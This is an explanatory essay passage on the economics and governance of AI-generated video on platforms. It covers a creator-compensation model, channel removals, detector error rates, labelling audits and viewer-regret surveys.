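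Some makers of AI videos are publicly named and care how viewers respond. NPR (2025) spoke to one, Garilao, whose videos have nearly 500 million views. He used to be upset when commenters called his work slop, but now he gives those comments a heart and thanks people for their engagement.

Channels that are easy to create also weaken some remedies modellers have proposed. In the model of Hu and colleagues, a platform motivates creators to do good work by threatening never to recommend them again. That threat has little effect on someone who can start over under another name the same day.

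### Paying people to make what machines neglect

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models the economics of a platform that can't tell AI content from human work. Each creator can make their own kind of content by hand at a cost, generate something with AI for nothing, or stay out. The generator produces some kinds of content more often than others, and creators who use it don't control which kind they get. The revenue from one item of kind *y* is

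$$V(y) = (1-\gamma)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where *p* is the share of viewers who want that kind, *q* is its supply, γ is the platform's cut, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly scarcity raises earnings.

In an invented case with α = 1/2, half the viewers want pet videos and half want history lectures, but the generator produces pet videos 80% of the time. An item earns its creator 1 when supply matches demand, and making it by hand costs 0.7. Without AI, all creators work by hand and keep 0.3 per item. With AI, they all switch to the generator and earn 0.95 on average. Lectures are now scarce, so a handmade one would earn 1.58, or 0.88 after costs. That is still less than 0.95, so nobody makes one, and total engagement falls by about 5%. Creators are much better off, but the platform loses revenue and the history audience has too few lectures.

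The platform could pay a bonus for every lecture, whether a person or AI made it. It wouldn't need an AI detector, because creators who make lectures by hand would get the bonus every time, while those who use the generator would get it only one time in five. With a bonus of 0.2, about 3.5% of creators would return to making lectures by hand, and lectures would rise from 20% to 23% of the supply. But if the platform and creators split revenue equally, this bonus would cost the platform more than four times what it brought in. Chaimanowong shows that a better-designed payment can raise both profit and engagement.

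The model covers only variety. It assumes that all items of a given kind are equally good and that none contains bait, so the flood of machine-made content does harm by leaving some tastes unserved, not by making viewers regret what they watched. It also assumes that creators accept whatever the generator produces. Real creators choose their prompts and repeat what sells, which could lead them to fill neglected niches or to make whatever is hardest to stop watching.

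### Removing, labelling and losing interest

In December 2025, a YouTube spokesperson said the company had taken down all of a group of these channels that *The Guardian* had flagged for spreading political misinformation. The spokesperson cited rules against spam and deception and said that YouTube enforces its policies regardless of how content is made (statement reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). The payment rules of July 2026 likewise exclude repetitive and manipulative videos, but not AI videos as such.

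A policy of removing AI channels could easily harm people who make videos by hand. Suppose a detector caught 95% of AI channels and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest. Among Kapwing's 15,000 channels, it would correctly flag about 264 AI channels and wrongly flag about 442 others. A person who loses years of work and an audience has much more reason to complain than someone who generated a channel last week.

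Labels are a milder remedy. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labels reduced engagement with AI content, which also gives creators a reason not to disclose it. Their own audit, which has not been peer-reviewed, found that platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in posts on high-risk subjects. Those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. When the researchers uploaded AI content that carried standard markers of its origin, the platforms labelled 61% of it. Even a perfect label would show only how a video was made, and viewers can regret watching a filmed video just as much.

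Many viewers already dislike AI-generated content, but that may not stop them from watching it. The problem may therefore persist, although some people expect it to fade as viewers tire of such content. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) cites research in which 70% of people felt that AI-generated content would harm their experience of social media. It also cites a study in which AI tools increased engagement while lowering perceived quality. Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments and found both resistance and amusement. Their sample probably overstates the hostility because they searched for the phrase "AI slop", which people who enjoy the videos have less reason to use.

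Viewers will probably tire of the cat dramas, as MrBeast believes they tire of every format. But producers can replace a worn-out format for almost nothing, so the search for what captures attention would end only if viewers rejected everything that looked machine-made. Surveys may therefore stay effective longer than labels. If a platform asks viewers the next day whether a video was worth their time and ranks by the answers, novelty won't help a format once people regret watching it, and the platform doesn't have to work out who or what made the video.
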